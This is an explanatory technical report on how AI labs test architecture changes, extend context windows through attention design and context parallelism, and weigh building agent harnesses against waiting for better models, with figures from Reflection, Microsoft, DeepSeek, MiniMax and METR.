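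According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection accepts a change if it reliably improves efficiency, measured in FLOPs, across the model sizes on the ladder and doesn't harm stability or scores on practical tasks. The company treats a difference as real only if it exceeds 5% in either direction, which corresponds to a difference in loss of less than 0.004 on the invented lab's curve. Reflection applies the same test to changes in data and number formats, so a systems proposal such as using shorter numbers has to pass it too.

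By this standard, the 3% advantage of Microsoft's shared-expert design might not exist. Microsoft's ladder may be less noisy than Reflection's, but a lab would be unwise to assign engineers to a 26% speed-up for such a small advantage.

A lab that applies the threshold to one change at a time could also miss ten real gains of 3%, which together would compound to about 34%. Reflection periodically combines many proposals and trains them together at the next-largest size. If the result matches the projection, the bundle becomes the new baseline. Training the changes together also reveals any that work separately but interfere with each other.

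### What small training runs miss

Reflection reports that its scaling predictions held across four orders of magnitude of compute, and that Beam reached the loss the ladder had predicted. Small-scale tests were a less reliable guide for an earlier Microsoft model. Microsoft compared two mixtures of training data, one heavy in science and mathematics and the other about half code. Small models trained on the science-heavy mixture did better on science tests. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. Midway through, the code-heavy model overtook the other on the same science tests.

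Finding this out took two runs of about 2.8×10^24 FLOPs, each nearly as large as Beam's pretraining. Microsoft suspects two data sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Reflection tries to catch such problems earlier by shrinking the pool of data for its small models, so they repeat each source about as often as the full-size model will.

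Extrapolation can also underrate a design. Tian and colleagues measured the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models and found that it grows with compute, an effect that Davidson illustrated with made-up figures.

Stability is harder to predict. One of Tencent's two successful changes, which moves some of the operations that keep numbers in a normal range, failed when the researchers increased the model's size from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters. Training broke down within the first 3,500 steps from all three random starts they tried. Such a failure may come from the settings rather than the design, however. A design with several parallel streams between layers also broke down at 3 billion parameters, although DeepSeek has trained much larger models with parallel streams.

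Scalable softmax, which adjusts how sharply attention focuses based on the text's length, also failed at that size. Beam uses a gentler version of it to handle longer texts. The Tencent models trained on only 1,024 tokens at a time, so they could hardly have shown that benefit.

Loss can be a misleading measure of how much harm a change does. In the Tencent test, a different attention formula raised the loss by 2.4% and lowered the average score by 16 percentage points, while scalable softmax raised the loss by 3.0% but lowered the score by only 6 points. An efficiency test would have wrongly ranked scalable softmax as the worse of the two, though it would probably have rejected both, since a 2.4% higher loss on the invented lab's curve means an efficiency gain of only about 0.54.

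None of these scores includes the cost of serving the model. Microsoft trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, several times as many as in its architecture tests, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Serving speed also affects reinforcement learning, because the lab has to generate the rollouts. Microsoft's largest such run used 4,096 chips to generate rollouts and 768 to train on them. A design that took 10% longer to train would need about 77 more chips to keep up, while one that took 10% longer to generate text would need about 410 more, which the efficiency gain in training time leaves out.

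A design can also behave differently once reinforcement learning starts. Microsoft generates rollouts and trains on them with separate software, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Over a long rollout, these differences can build up and destabilise training. Microsoft found 16-bit numbers more stable than the shorter formats it tried, so reinforcement learning loses the speed of the 8-bit arithmetic it used in pretraining. A tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert, so the training software has to reuse the experts chosen during the rollout.

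The benefits of some pretraining choices appear only at this later stage. Labs usually reduce the learning rate to about a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining. Microsoft stopped at a tenth because its models did better after reinforcement learning that way. It says that putting every candidate data mixture through the later stages of training would be too expensive, and this is presumably also true for every candidate architecture.

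## Extending the context window: architecture, training and serving

A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. MAI-Base-1 has a window of 256,000 tokens, while Beam and DeepSeek's V4 models have a million. AI agents have made long windows valuable, because every file an agent opens and every error message it gets adds to the text. Software outside the model can retrieve or summarise text to save space, but agents still fill long windows.

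A lab can lengthen the context window through systems engineering, by spreading the extra work over more machines, or through model research, by designing a model that requires less work. Because both approaches produce the same feature, their trade-offs are unusually easy to compare.

### What a million tokens cost

In attention, each head produces a query for the current token, a list of numbers that it compares with the keys of all the earlier tokens. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, give the arithmetic for reading a text in one layer:

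**attention FLOPs = 2 × query heads × head size × tokens²**

Beam has 48 query heads of 128 numbers each, so attention over a million tokens takes about 1.2×10^16 FLOPs in every layer that attends to the whole text. If all 52 layers did so, attention would take 6.4×10^17 FLOPs, nearly 14 times as much as the rest of the model, which does 2 FLOPs per token for each of its 23.4 billion active parameters. The two would be equal at about 73,000 tokens. Beyond that length, attention would take most of the compute, and its FLOPs would quadruple every time the text doubled.

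The KV cache grows only in proportion to length, but it takes up memory for as long as the conversation is active. Its size in bytes is 2 (for a key and a value) × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per value. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 8 KV heads of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per value, a million tokens would need

2 × 52 × 8 × 128 × 1,000,000 × 2 ≈ 213 GB

if every layer attended to the whole text. One conversation would nearly fill three 80-gigabyte chips. The model also has to read the cache again for every token it writes, and a chip that reads 3.35 terabytes per second would need 64 milliseconds each time.

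Only about one in six of Beam's layers is global, attending to the whole text. The others are local and look back 512 tokens, so their caches stop growing at that length and take up about 90 MB in total. If nine layers are global, their caches would need about 37 GB for a million tokens. Reflection's list of the global layers that feed Beam's token-guessing module suggests that there are eight, which would need 33 GB. With nine, attention takes 2.4 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, compared with 14 times if every layer were global.

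### Spreading a long text over machines

Context parallelism divides one text among several chips. Microsoft AI uses a version called Ulysses, in which each chip holds one stretch of the text for most of the calculation. For attention, the chips exchange data so that each has the whole text for a few of the heads, then exchange the results so that each has its own stretch again. MAI-Base-1 has eight KV heads, so dividing a text among more than eight chips this way requires some chips to hold copies of the same keys and values.

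Other versions keep each chip's stretch of text in place during attention, which can leave the chips with unequal work. If four chips each take a quarter of a text, the last has seven times as much attention work as the first, because its tokens have more text before them. Reflection avoids this by reordering the text in a zigzag. With four chips, the text is cut into eight pieces. The first chip gets pieces one and eight, the second gets two and seven, and so on, so that each has the same amount of work. Reflection's attention code accepted only certain document lengths, so its engineers padded documents with blank tokens, then changed the training software so that it didn't send the blanks to experts.

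A new attention design can break such arrangements. V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, and a group of tokens may be split across two chips, so DeepSeek had to write a two-step exchange. Each chip first passes its last few unmerged entries to the next chip, which merges them with its own. Then all the chips share their merged entries.

Context parallelism doesn't reduce the total work, so the lab needs more chips and network traffic to handle longer contexts. Storing the cache at lower precision reduces the memory needed. V4 uses 16 bits for each of the 64 numbers that encode a token's position and 8 bits for each of the other numbers in an entry, which nearly halves the cache. V4.1-Flash goes down to 4 bits. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of quality, but it trained the model with the 4-bit cache, so this saving required model researchers and systems engineers to cooperate.

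A server can also move part of the cache to the host processor's memory, which is larger than the chip's own memory but slower for the chip to access. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) gives figures for DeepSeek-V4 with 32 conversations of about 64,000 tokens each. The chip permanently holds 0.5 GB of cache, and the host's memory holds 14.1 GB, all from the 21 layers that compress the text least.

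Agents add a storage problem because they pause to run a tool and then continue with a slightly longer text. The server must either keep the old cache or process the whole text again. DeepSeek keeps the cache on disk or in host memory, but the local layers complicate this. Each local layer's values depend on the layer below, which attends one window further back, so rebuilding them exactly for V4.1-Flash's 40 layers would require reprocessing 40 windows of text. DeepSeek reprocesses only one window and accepts slightly wrong values, which had a negligible effect on quality in its experiments. This approach and a smaller global cache together reduced the amount the server stores to about an eighth of what V4-Flash requires.

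Long texts also make it harder to guess tokens ahead. Reflection limited Beam's guessing module to the last 4,096 tokens to keep its compute constant. On coding tasks, each check by the main model produced an average of 5.7 tokens for prompts under 2,000 tokens and 4.2 for prompts of 64,000 to 128,000. Most of the speed-up therefore remains with long prompts, even though the module uses only a small part of the text.

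Reading a prompt mainly requires fast arithmetic and writing an answer mainly requires fast memory, so a lab can run the two jobs on separate machines and tune each group for its job. The cache then has to be sent over the network, and the transfer time depends heavily on the architecture. The table uses a rate of 50 gigabytes per second, which is how fast a chip in Beam's cluster can send data to another rack.

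| Model | Cache for one million tokens | Time to send it over one link |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, if all 52 layers were global and no heads shared keys and values | 1,278 GB | 26 seconds |
| Beam, if all 52 layers were global | 213 GB | 4.3 seconds |
| Beam, with nine global layers | 37 GB | 0.7 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 GB | 0.02 seconds |

Engineers can hide some of this delay by sending finished layers while the machine is still processing the input, or by using several links at once. But the first two designs would use so much memory and bandwidth that a lab could serve very few such conversations.

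### Giving attention less to read

The simplest architectural change is to let several query heads share one set of keys and values. Beam's 48 query heads share 8 sets, which makes the cache a sixth of the size it would be if each head had its own. The query heads in a group can still weigh the text differently, but they use the same keys and values.

Local layers save more but carry a bigger risk. A layer with a 512-token window can use information from 100,000 tokens earlier only if other layers have passed it along. Beam and MAI-Base-1 both use five local layers for each global one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) warns that very small windows or too many local layers can badly harm performance, especially on long texts. Its remedy is an attention sink, a learned value that lets a head give little or no weight to any of the available tokens. With sinks, models that mixed local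 and global layers matched or beat models with only global ones. Reflection found sinks less helpful for long texts than a learned gate that reduces a head's output, so the best remedy may depend on the rest of the design.

V4's compressed attention uses two kinds of layer. One merges the text at a ratio of 4 tokens to an entry and attends only to the most relevant entries, while the other merges 128 tokens into each entry and attends to every entry. An entry that stands for 128 tokens can't preserve every name and number in them, and nearby text usually matters most, so both kinds of layer also keep a short window of recent tokens unmerged.

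Linear attention goes furthest, replacing the growing cache with a fixed-size table that it updates with every token. Each new token therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the text gets, but the table can't hold everything in a text that keeps growing. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) measured how far back different layers attended during agents' tasks. Full-attention layers generally drew on more distant tokens than linear ones, including in Qwen3-Next, where one layer in four uses full attention. This suggests that linear layers make less use of long texts, although attention distance alone doesn't show whether the answers were worse.

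### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese lab, adopted linear attention early. Its MiniMax-Text-01 mixed linear and full-attention layers, and the reasoning model described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reused the lab's version of linear attention, called lightning attention. M1's successor, M2, went back to full attention in all 62 layers. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* lists 8 KV heads per layer and a window of 196,608 tokens. If each head has 128 dimensions, a full window takes about 50 GB of cache, more than Beam needs for a text five times as long.

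*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by M2's pretraining lead Haohai Sun, explains that the mixed design had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time and in small models. At a larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which combines several facts in sequence. MiniMax built a test for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in an even bigger model, or whether the design had other weaknesses. Harder tasks also need far more experiment compute to give a clear result, which is a drawback for a method meant to save compute.

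Linear attention also had systems problems. In theory, it needs less compute than full attention once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. In practice, memory access slowed many linear designs so much, even in training, that much of the chip's arithmetic capacity went unused. They were also more sensitive to rounding, which makes it harder to store their state at low precision. Serving software still needed ways to reuse earlier computation when a conversation continued (prefix caching) and to guess tokens ahead (speculative decoding). Sun expected engineers to solve all of these problems, so quality seems to have been the more serious obstacle.

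MiniMax also tried local layers and rejected them, because performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. It had taken a model already pretrained with full attention and tried to convert it by training it further. According to Sun, this failed because the heads that find distant information form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. The result therefore supports choosing an attention design before the main run. It is much weaker evidence against using local layers from the beginning, as Beam and MAI-Base-1 did.

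Other researchers took MiniMax's account seriously. Within days, Scholak (2025) wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that when he heard a major lab had found a method unworkable at scale, his first instinct was to listen, even though his own team had committed heavily to mixed designs. Few teams have the resources to reproduce a failure that appears only in large models.

### Sparse attention holds up

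DeepSeek's V3.2, the last model before V4, instead uses sparse attention. A small component called an indexer quickly scores each earlier token, and the main attention reads only the highest-scoring ones. V4 applies the same method to merged entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's FLOPs for each new token and 10% of its cache. DeepSeek estimates that V4's cache is about 2% of the size that a common design with eight KV heads would need.

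V4.1-Flash also shares work between layers. Some layers create cache entries and select among them, others make a new selection from an earlier layer's entries, and the rest reuse both the entries and the selection. The upper 20 layers calculate their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most of a prompt can skip most of the upper half of the model. V4.1-Flash therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation needed to write a token by only a quarter.

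Quality has not visibly suffered. In DeepSeek's tests, the smaller V4 base model beat the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks, and the V4.1-Flash base model roughly matched the larger V4 base model in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third as many parameters. But DeepSeek also changed its data and other parts of the architecture, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the attention design.

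MiniMax has run a better-controlled test. Lai and colleagues, who include Sun, trained a model with 109 billion parameters from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, and compared their sparse attention with ordinary attention with grouped heads. The two performed about equally on benchmarks. MiniMax's version divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each group of query heads, an indexer selects 16 blocks, always including the current one, so each token attends to at most 2,048 others. The arithmetic in each layer becomes

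**sparse attention FLOPs = KV heads × indexer head size × tokens² + 4 × query heads × head size × tokens × selected tokens**

The first part is the indexer's work, which still grows with the square of the text's length. It is much smaller than the work of full attention because the indexer has fewer heads and only scores the text. With Beam's head counts and an indexer head dimension of 128, a million-token text would need about an eleventh of the FLOPs of full attention, and the indexer would use 95% of that reduced total. MiniMax's own configuration reduces FLOPs further, by a factor of 28.4.

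The code that runs on the chip determines how much of that saving users notice. The obvious method fetches the selected blocks separately for each token. It does about as many FLOPs per byte as there are query heads sharing a KV head (six in Beam), which leaves the arithmetic units idle while data arrives from memory. MiniMax's code takes each block in turn and gathers all the tokens that selected it, which raises the ratio to about 85 FLOPs per byte. With this code, the test model processed a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast as with ordinary attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast, both well short of the 28.4-fold saving.

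Model researchers also had to find a way to train the indexer. Each block is either selected or left out, so gradients can't pass through the selection to train the indexer. MiniMax instead trains it to match the main attention's weighting of the tokens. For the first few training steps, the main attention covers all the tokens, so the untrained indexer can't exclude important text.

MiniMax adopted the design for M3, a model with about 428 billion parameters and a window of a million tokens. MiniMax says that at that length M3 processes input 9 times as fast as M2 and generates output 15 times as fast. The published comparison of quality goes up to only 109 billion parameters, and the earlier linear design had also passed its tests in smaller models, so the new design may still reduce quality at full size in ways the comparison did not show. But other labs have reached the same conclusion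 about sparse attention, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists versions from Qwen and LongCat.

Sparse attention probably loses less than linear attention because it keeps the whole text and can look up any part of it later. Keeping the whole text also means that the cache doesn't shrink, so DeepSeek had to reduce it separately by merging entries, sharing them between layers and storing them in fewer bits. Each new design also creates work for the people who serve it. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, write that besides loading M3, they had to make its sparse attention work with cached prompts, token guessing and 8-bit expert layers.

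### Training for length

A model has to be trained to use long texts, even if a smaller cache or more chips make room for them. Labs do this near the end of training, when it takes the least compute. Reflection pretrained Beam on sequences of 16,384 tokens, then trained it on 850 billion tokens at a sequence length of 32,000 and finally on 100 billion tokens at 512,000.

Beam therefore never trained on anything longer than half of its advertised window, and must extrapolate over the rest. Its design helps with this. The global layers receive no information about a token's position, so longer sequences don't give them new position values, and the local layers only attend over distances of up to 512. Beam also uses a version of scalable softmax to offset attention's tendency to spread more thinly over more tokens. It multiplies the attention scores of the token at position *p* by (1 + *p*/2048)^0.1,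 which is about 1.25 at the end of a pretraining sequence and 1.9 at a million tokens.

The architecture also affects how much compute this training takes. If a single document fills the 512,000 tokens, processing the average token with nine global layers takes 2.2 times as much compute as it would without attention. With 52 global layers, it would take about 8 times as much.

Microsoft also extended MAI-Base-1's context window in steps, from 16,000 tokens to 64,000 and then to 256,000, because training on long sequences uses the chips inefficiently. The last step used 140 billion training tokens. Both labs spent only about 0.4% of their training tokens at the longest length.

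Microsoft tested this approach by training four small models on a trillion tokens each, at context lengths of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. It then trained the 32,000-token model on about 100 billion more tokens at a length of 256,000. On computer code with 128,000 tokens of context, this model predicted the text as well as the one trained at that length throughout. All the models did about equally well on short texts. Most of the improvement came within the first tenth of the final stage, which suggests to Microsoft that the model already had the necessary skills and only had to adjust to unfamiliar positions. The company still chose a longer middle stage than these tests called for, because it knew less about how context length would affect reinforcement learning.

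Microsoft and Reflection disagree about how much the data mixture matters when extending context. Microsoft tried giving long documents more weight and found no meaningful benefit, so it reused the mixture from the previous stage. Reflection found that the mixture mattered a lot, because gains on long texts often came with losses on other skills. It tried many combinations and chose 50% naturally long material such as books and code repositories, 15% artificial exercises, and 35% material from earlier stages to limit forgetting. Reflection was training for twice the context length and judged its mixtures on a range of benchmarks, while Microsoft relied mainly on prediction loss. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

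### How much of the window models use

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. Microsoft's tests on MAI-Base-1 and smaller models show that a lab could honestly report different usable windows depending on the test it chose. One test measured how well a model predicted the last 16,000 tokens of a code repository as it was given more of the preceding code. After the extension stage, predictions kept improving up to 256,000 tokens. Without that stage, they got worse once the text was more than about twice as long as in training. In a question-answering test, however, a model trained at 32,000 tokens could still find answers in texts four times that length.

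In the same question-answering test, models given texts longer than those they were trained on had more trouble with facts near the end than with facts near the beginning, even though the end was closest to the question. Microsoft's explanation is that only the beginning falls within the positions the model was trained on. The extension stage removed this weakness.

Microsoft also tested whether irrelevant text makes the model's predictions worse. It split a document in two and inserted unrelated text between the halves, up to a total of 256,000 tokens. The extended model predicted the second half almost equally well however far away the first half was. Without the extension, the model's predictions became much worse as the distance grew.

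Most of the published evidence on performance at a million tokens comes from the labs that sell or release the models. DeepSeek says V4 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests at that length. Reflection tested Beam's base model on RULER, a set of artificial exercises that mostly involve finding and tracking information in long texts. Performance held up at lengths of up to a million tokens, so the extrapolation beyond 512,000 tokens works at least for tasks of this kind.

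Results are less consistent on tests that require more reasoning. Reflection reports that Beam scored 67.5% on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts, compared with 61.9% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning across several long documents, Nemotron was slightly ahead, with 79.3% to Beam's 78.2%. Each score is a single average, so it doesn't show whether a model gets worse as its context window fills up.

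The AA-LCR results suggest that a model can reason well over long texts with a small cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 84.0%, nearly 6 points more than Beam, with about a fortieth of the cache per token. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the higher score to the attention design, but any harm from the compression was small enough for those other differences to offset.

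## Building software around a model or waiting for a better model

A model can work on a text much longer than its context window if separate software chooses what the model reads at each step. That software is part of the harness, which also gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Many researchers call the harness a scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for writing software. A lab can improve a harness without retraining the model, but the next model may make the improvement unnecessary.

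### What a harness does

Suppose a user asks an agent why a billing program sometimes charges customers twice. The program's code and logs total 5 million tokens, but the model's context window holds 200,000.

The harness first gives the model standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools and the user's request. The model then has to find the relevant files, a step called retrieval. BM25, a common retrieval method, ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight.

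To search or run anything, the model writes a tool call, a short command in an agreed format. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. Researchers call this loop ReAct.

After a few dozen calls, the context is nearly full. The harness then asks a model to summarise the older part and replaces that part with the summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a log entry that matters later, the model may never look for it again. The model can reduce this risk by saving its findings and a to-do list in a file and reopening it after compaction. Claude Code also reads a file of standing notes called CLAUDE.md. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says the idea came from users who were already writing such files for the model, according to Versolexis' podcast transcript *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*.

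The main model can also give part of the job to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model that starts with an empty context. The sub-agent might read 150,000 tokens of payment logs and return one paragraph, and only that paragraph enters the main model's context. But the main model has to write out each assignment, so it can't practically hand out thousands of them.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model delegate work by writing code. Their harness stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. For the billing problem, the model could write a loop that splits the input into 500 pieces of 10,000 tokens, sends each one to a second model with a question, and stores the answers in another variable. The harness shows the main model only the beginning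 of whatever the code prints, so its context fills slowly. When the code stores a final answer, the harness returns it to the user.

The researchers tested this on GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens. In the table, the first task is to answer questions about 1,000 documents, the second is to label and count nearly all the entries in a list, and the third is to compare nearly every pair of entries. Scores are out of 100.

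| Harness around GPT-5 | Documents (6–11 million tokens) | Counting (131,000 tokens) | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code tool with BM25 search | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive calls, one level | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive calls, three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

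OpenCode, an ordinary coding harness, did as well on the documents once the input was in a file. Recursion made the biggest difference on pairs, where the input took up only an eighth of GPT-5's window. A longer window would not have helped there, because the model needed a way to make many small comparisons. The comparison with compaction is less fair because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries to save money, while the stronger GPT-5-mini handled the recursive calls.

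Recursion can also worsen performance. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that one level of recursion improved complex reasoning but worsened simple retrieval. In the original experiments, Qwen3-Coder scored 66 on questions about code without recursive calls and 44 with three levels of recursion. It often made syntax errors, and deeper recursion gave it more chances to make them.

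### The case for working on the harness

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post criticising the AI evaluator METR, argues that much of the real-world progress around the arrival of Claude Code and Codex "came not from better models but from harnesses".

Harness work is also quick, whereas a new architecture has to wait for a training run. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that developers can connect systems built around a model to live data and control them more closely. They can also make more calls to the model when a better answer is worth the money.

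These gains add to what the model can already do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists cases in which only the harness changed. Automatically revising a harness raised GPT-5.4's score on TerminalBench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. Removing tools can also help. In tests at the software company Vercel, an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when it had 2 tools instead of 15.

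### The case for waiting

Cherny says that harness work can improve performance by "maybe 10-20%", but "the gain is wiped out with the next model". A team can then rebuild the harness for another temporary gain, or wait for a better model and get the improvement without the extra work. The newsletter Product Tapas reports that a framed copy of "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, hangs where the Claude Code team works.

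In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in human knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and a method that made better use of growing computing power overtook the earlier approach. Sutton adds that time researchers spend building in human knowledge is time they don't spend on methods that use more computation.

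Sutton's essay is about AI methods in general and doesn't mention software around language models, so applying it to harnesses is an extrapolation. A harness that sends every task through a planner, a coder and a reviewer builds in its designers' ideas about how to work, which is what Sutton warns against. His argument counts much less against a harness that lets a model run code or call itself 500 times, because that gives the model more computation and leaves the method to the model. Schiestle and Imbrie likewise object to reading the essay as "scale is all you need", and stress the words "general methods".

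Claude Code is a clear example of harness work losing its value. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said they had cut the system prompt by 80% for Anthropic's newest models. Older models had needed many examples, but the newer ones did better without them because their own ideas were more creative than the examples. Some fixed rules had also become a problem, such as an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface, which made little sense when the user wanted a quick correction to one line of text.

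Yet better models haven't ended work on the harness. The team needed many evaluations to find out what to remove, and it now maintains different prompts for different models. Cherny himself says no part of Claude Code is more than six months old, so Anthropic has been rebuilding its harness much more than waiting for better models.

### What the measurements show

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results that roughly test Cherny's claim. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6%, depending on the harness. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly matched the top of that range, solving 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness of only about 100 lines of Python. The later Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% with the same harness and 77.6% with the far more elaborate OpenHands. Different teams produced these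 results, so small differences between them mean little.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests the forum post's claim more directly. It compares harnesses by time horizon, meaning how long humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own harness, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the best-rated one. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

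However, METR's tasks leave the agent to work alone, while people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help even though no user was present. The post could still be right about everyday work in which a person checks in on the agent.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the best recent test on coding, compares three models in three harnesses on the same 642 tasks, with 50 minutes for each task and no internet access. One harness, mini-swe-agent, offers a single command-line tool, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. Five models run in mini-swe-agent scored between 87.2% and 97.5%, a gap of 10.3 points.

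The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness. The tasks were nearly too easy for the strongest models, so a harness could do little to improve their scores. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved between 21 and 32 depending on the harness, while the other two models each varied by at most four.

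Starace found much larger effects on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace tested five models with a ReAct loop and two harnesses that plan before acting. At the harder of two levels, Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between harnesses, and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but the results did not support this. The 28-point gap excludes runs disrupted by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct loop also had a web browser, while the other harnesses had a search tool, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Starace also switched off the models' own extended reasoning, which might have done some of the same planning.

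Scores on public leaderboards also differ widely between harnesses. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed SWE-bench entries and found a median range of 15.6 points between harnesses running the same model, and 12.0 points between models in the same harness. The entries aren't a controlled experiment, and even repeated entries of one model in one harness differed by a median of 5.4 points. In another comparison, cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software problems in a harness built for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one.

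The big gaps probably arise when one harness lacks something the task needs. METR and Dan et al. compared harnesses that were all adequate for their tasks and found little difference in accuracy for strong models. If this explanation is right, a lab gains most from its first adequate harness, and later refinements mainly make the work cheaper.

A harness can also distort model research, because it affects which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different harnesses agreed when ranking the same models, where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain. A lab that compares two candidate models in only one harness could therefore choose the wrong one for its product.

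### Training the model in its harness

A lab that makes both the model and the harness can also train them to work together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalls in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* that the company began 2025 aiming to build, by the end of the year, an agent that could do a software engineer's work. Its first harness, 10X, ran in a terminal. OpenAI then built versions of Codex for the terminal, the cloud and code editors, and another that reviews code.

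In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for its Codex harness. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described it as "really optimized for what people are using GPT-5 within Codex for". The model answered simple requests faster than earlier models and could work for up to seven hours on a complex restructuring of code. Its SWE-bench score was 74.5%, about the same as GPT-5's 74.9% on a slightly smaller set of tasks. Either the test didn't measure what had improved or the improvement was mostly in speed and persistence. Outsiders can't see the training data, so they can't tell how much the model gained from training specifically for Codex. METR, which used the ordinary GPT-5 in its comparison, thinks GPT-5-Codex might handle Codex much better but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

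Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, did poorly in their recursive harness. They ran a 480-billion-parameter model in the same harness and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 selected rollouts. The training focused on the main model's job of writing code and launching calls, because answering a call is much like answering any other question. Qwen3-8B's scores rose by a median of 28% across four tests on subjects different from the training tasks, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

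They also used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on texts of 64,000 tokens, and it improved on a harder version of the task with a million tokens. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how a recursive model reads only the text for the current subproblem at each step. This may help explain the improvement, because a longer input can mean more calls of a familiar size.

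This approach loses some of the speed advantage of harness work because it requires a training run. The lab's reinforcement learning system also has to run the harness for every rollout. If engineers later replace the tools, some of what the model learned may no longer apply.

### What moves into the model

Schiestle and Imbrie describe several techniques that began as software around a model and later became part of one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined them in one network, though the search through possible future moves stayed outside it. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. It overtook the earlier program after 72 hours of training on 4 chips, while AlphaGo had needed months on 48. AlphaGo Zero also learned without human games, so the combined network wasn't the only change.

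Chain-of-thought prompting took a similar path. People had found that models answered better when a prompt told them to reason step by step, and OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make this the default behaviour of its o1 model. Safety researchers also went from control vectors, which steer a model by changing its internal values while it runs, to developing circuit breakers, a training method that blocks harmful outputs from within the model.

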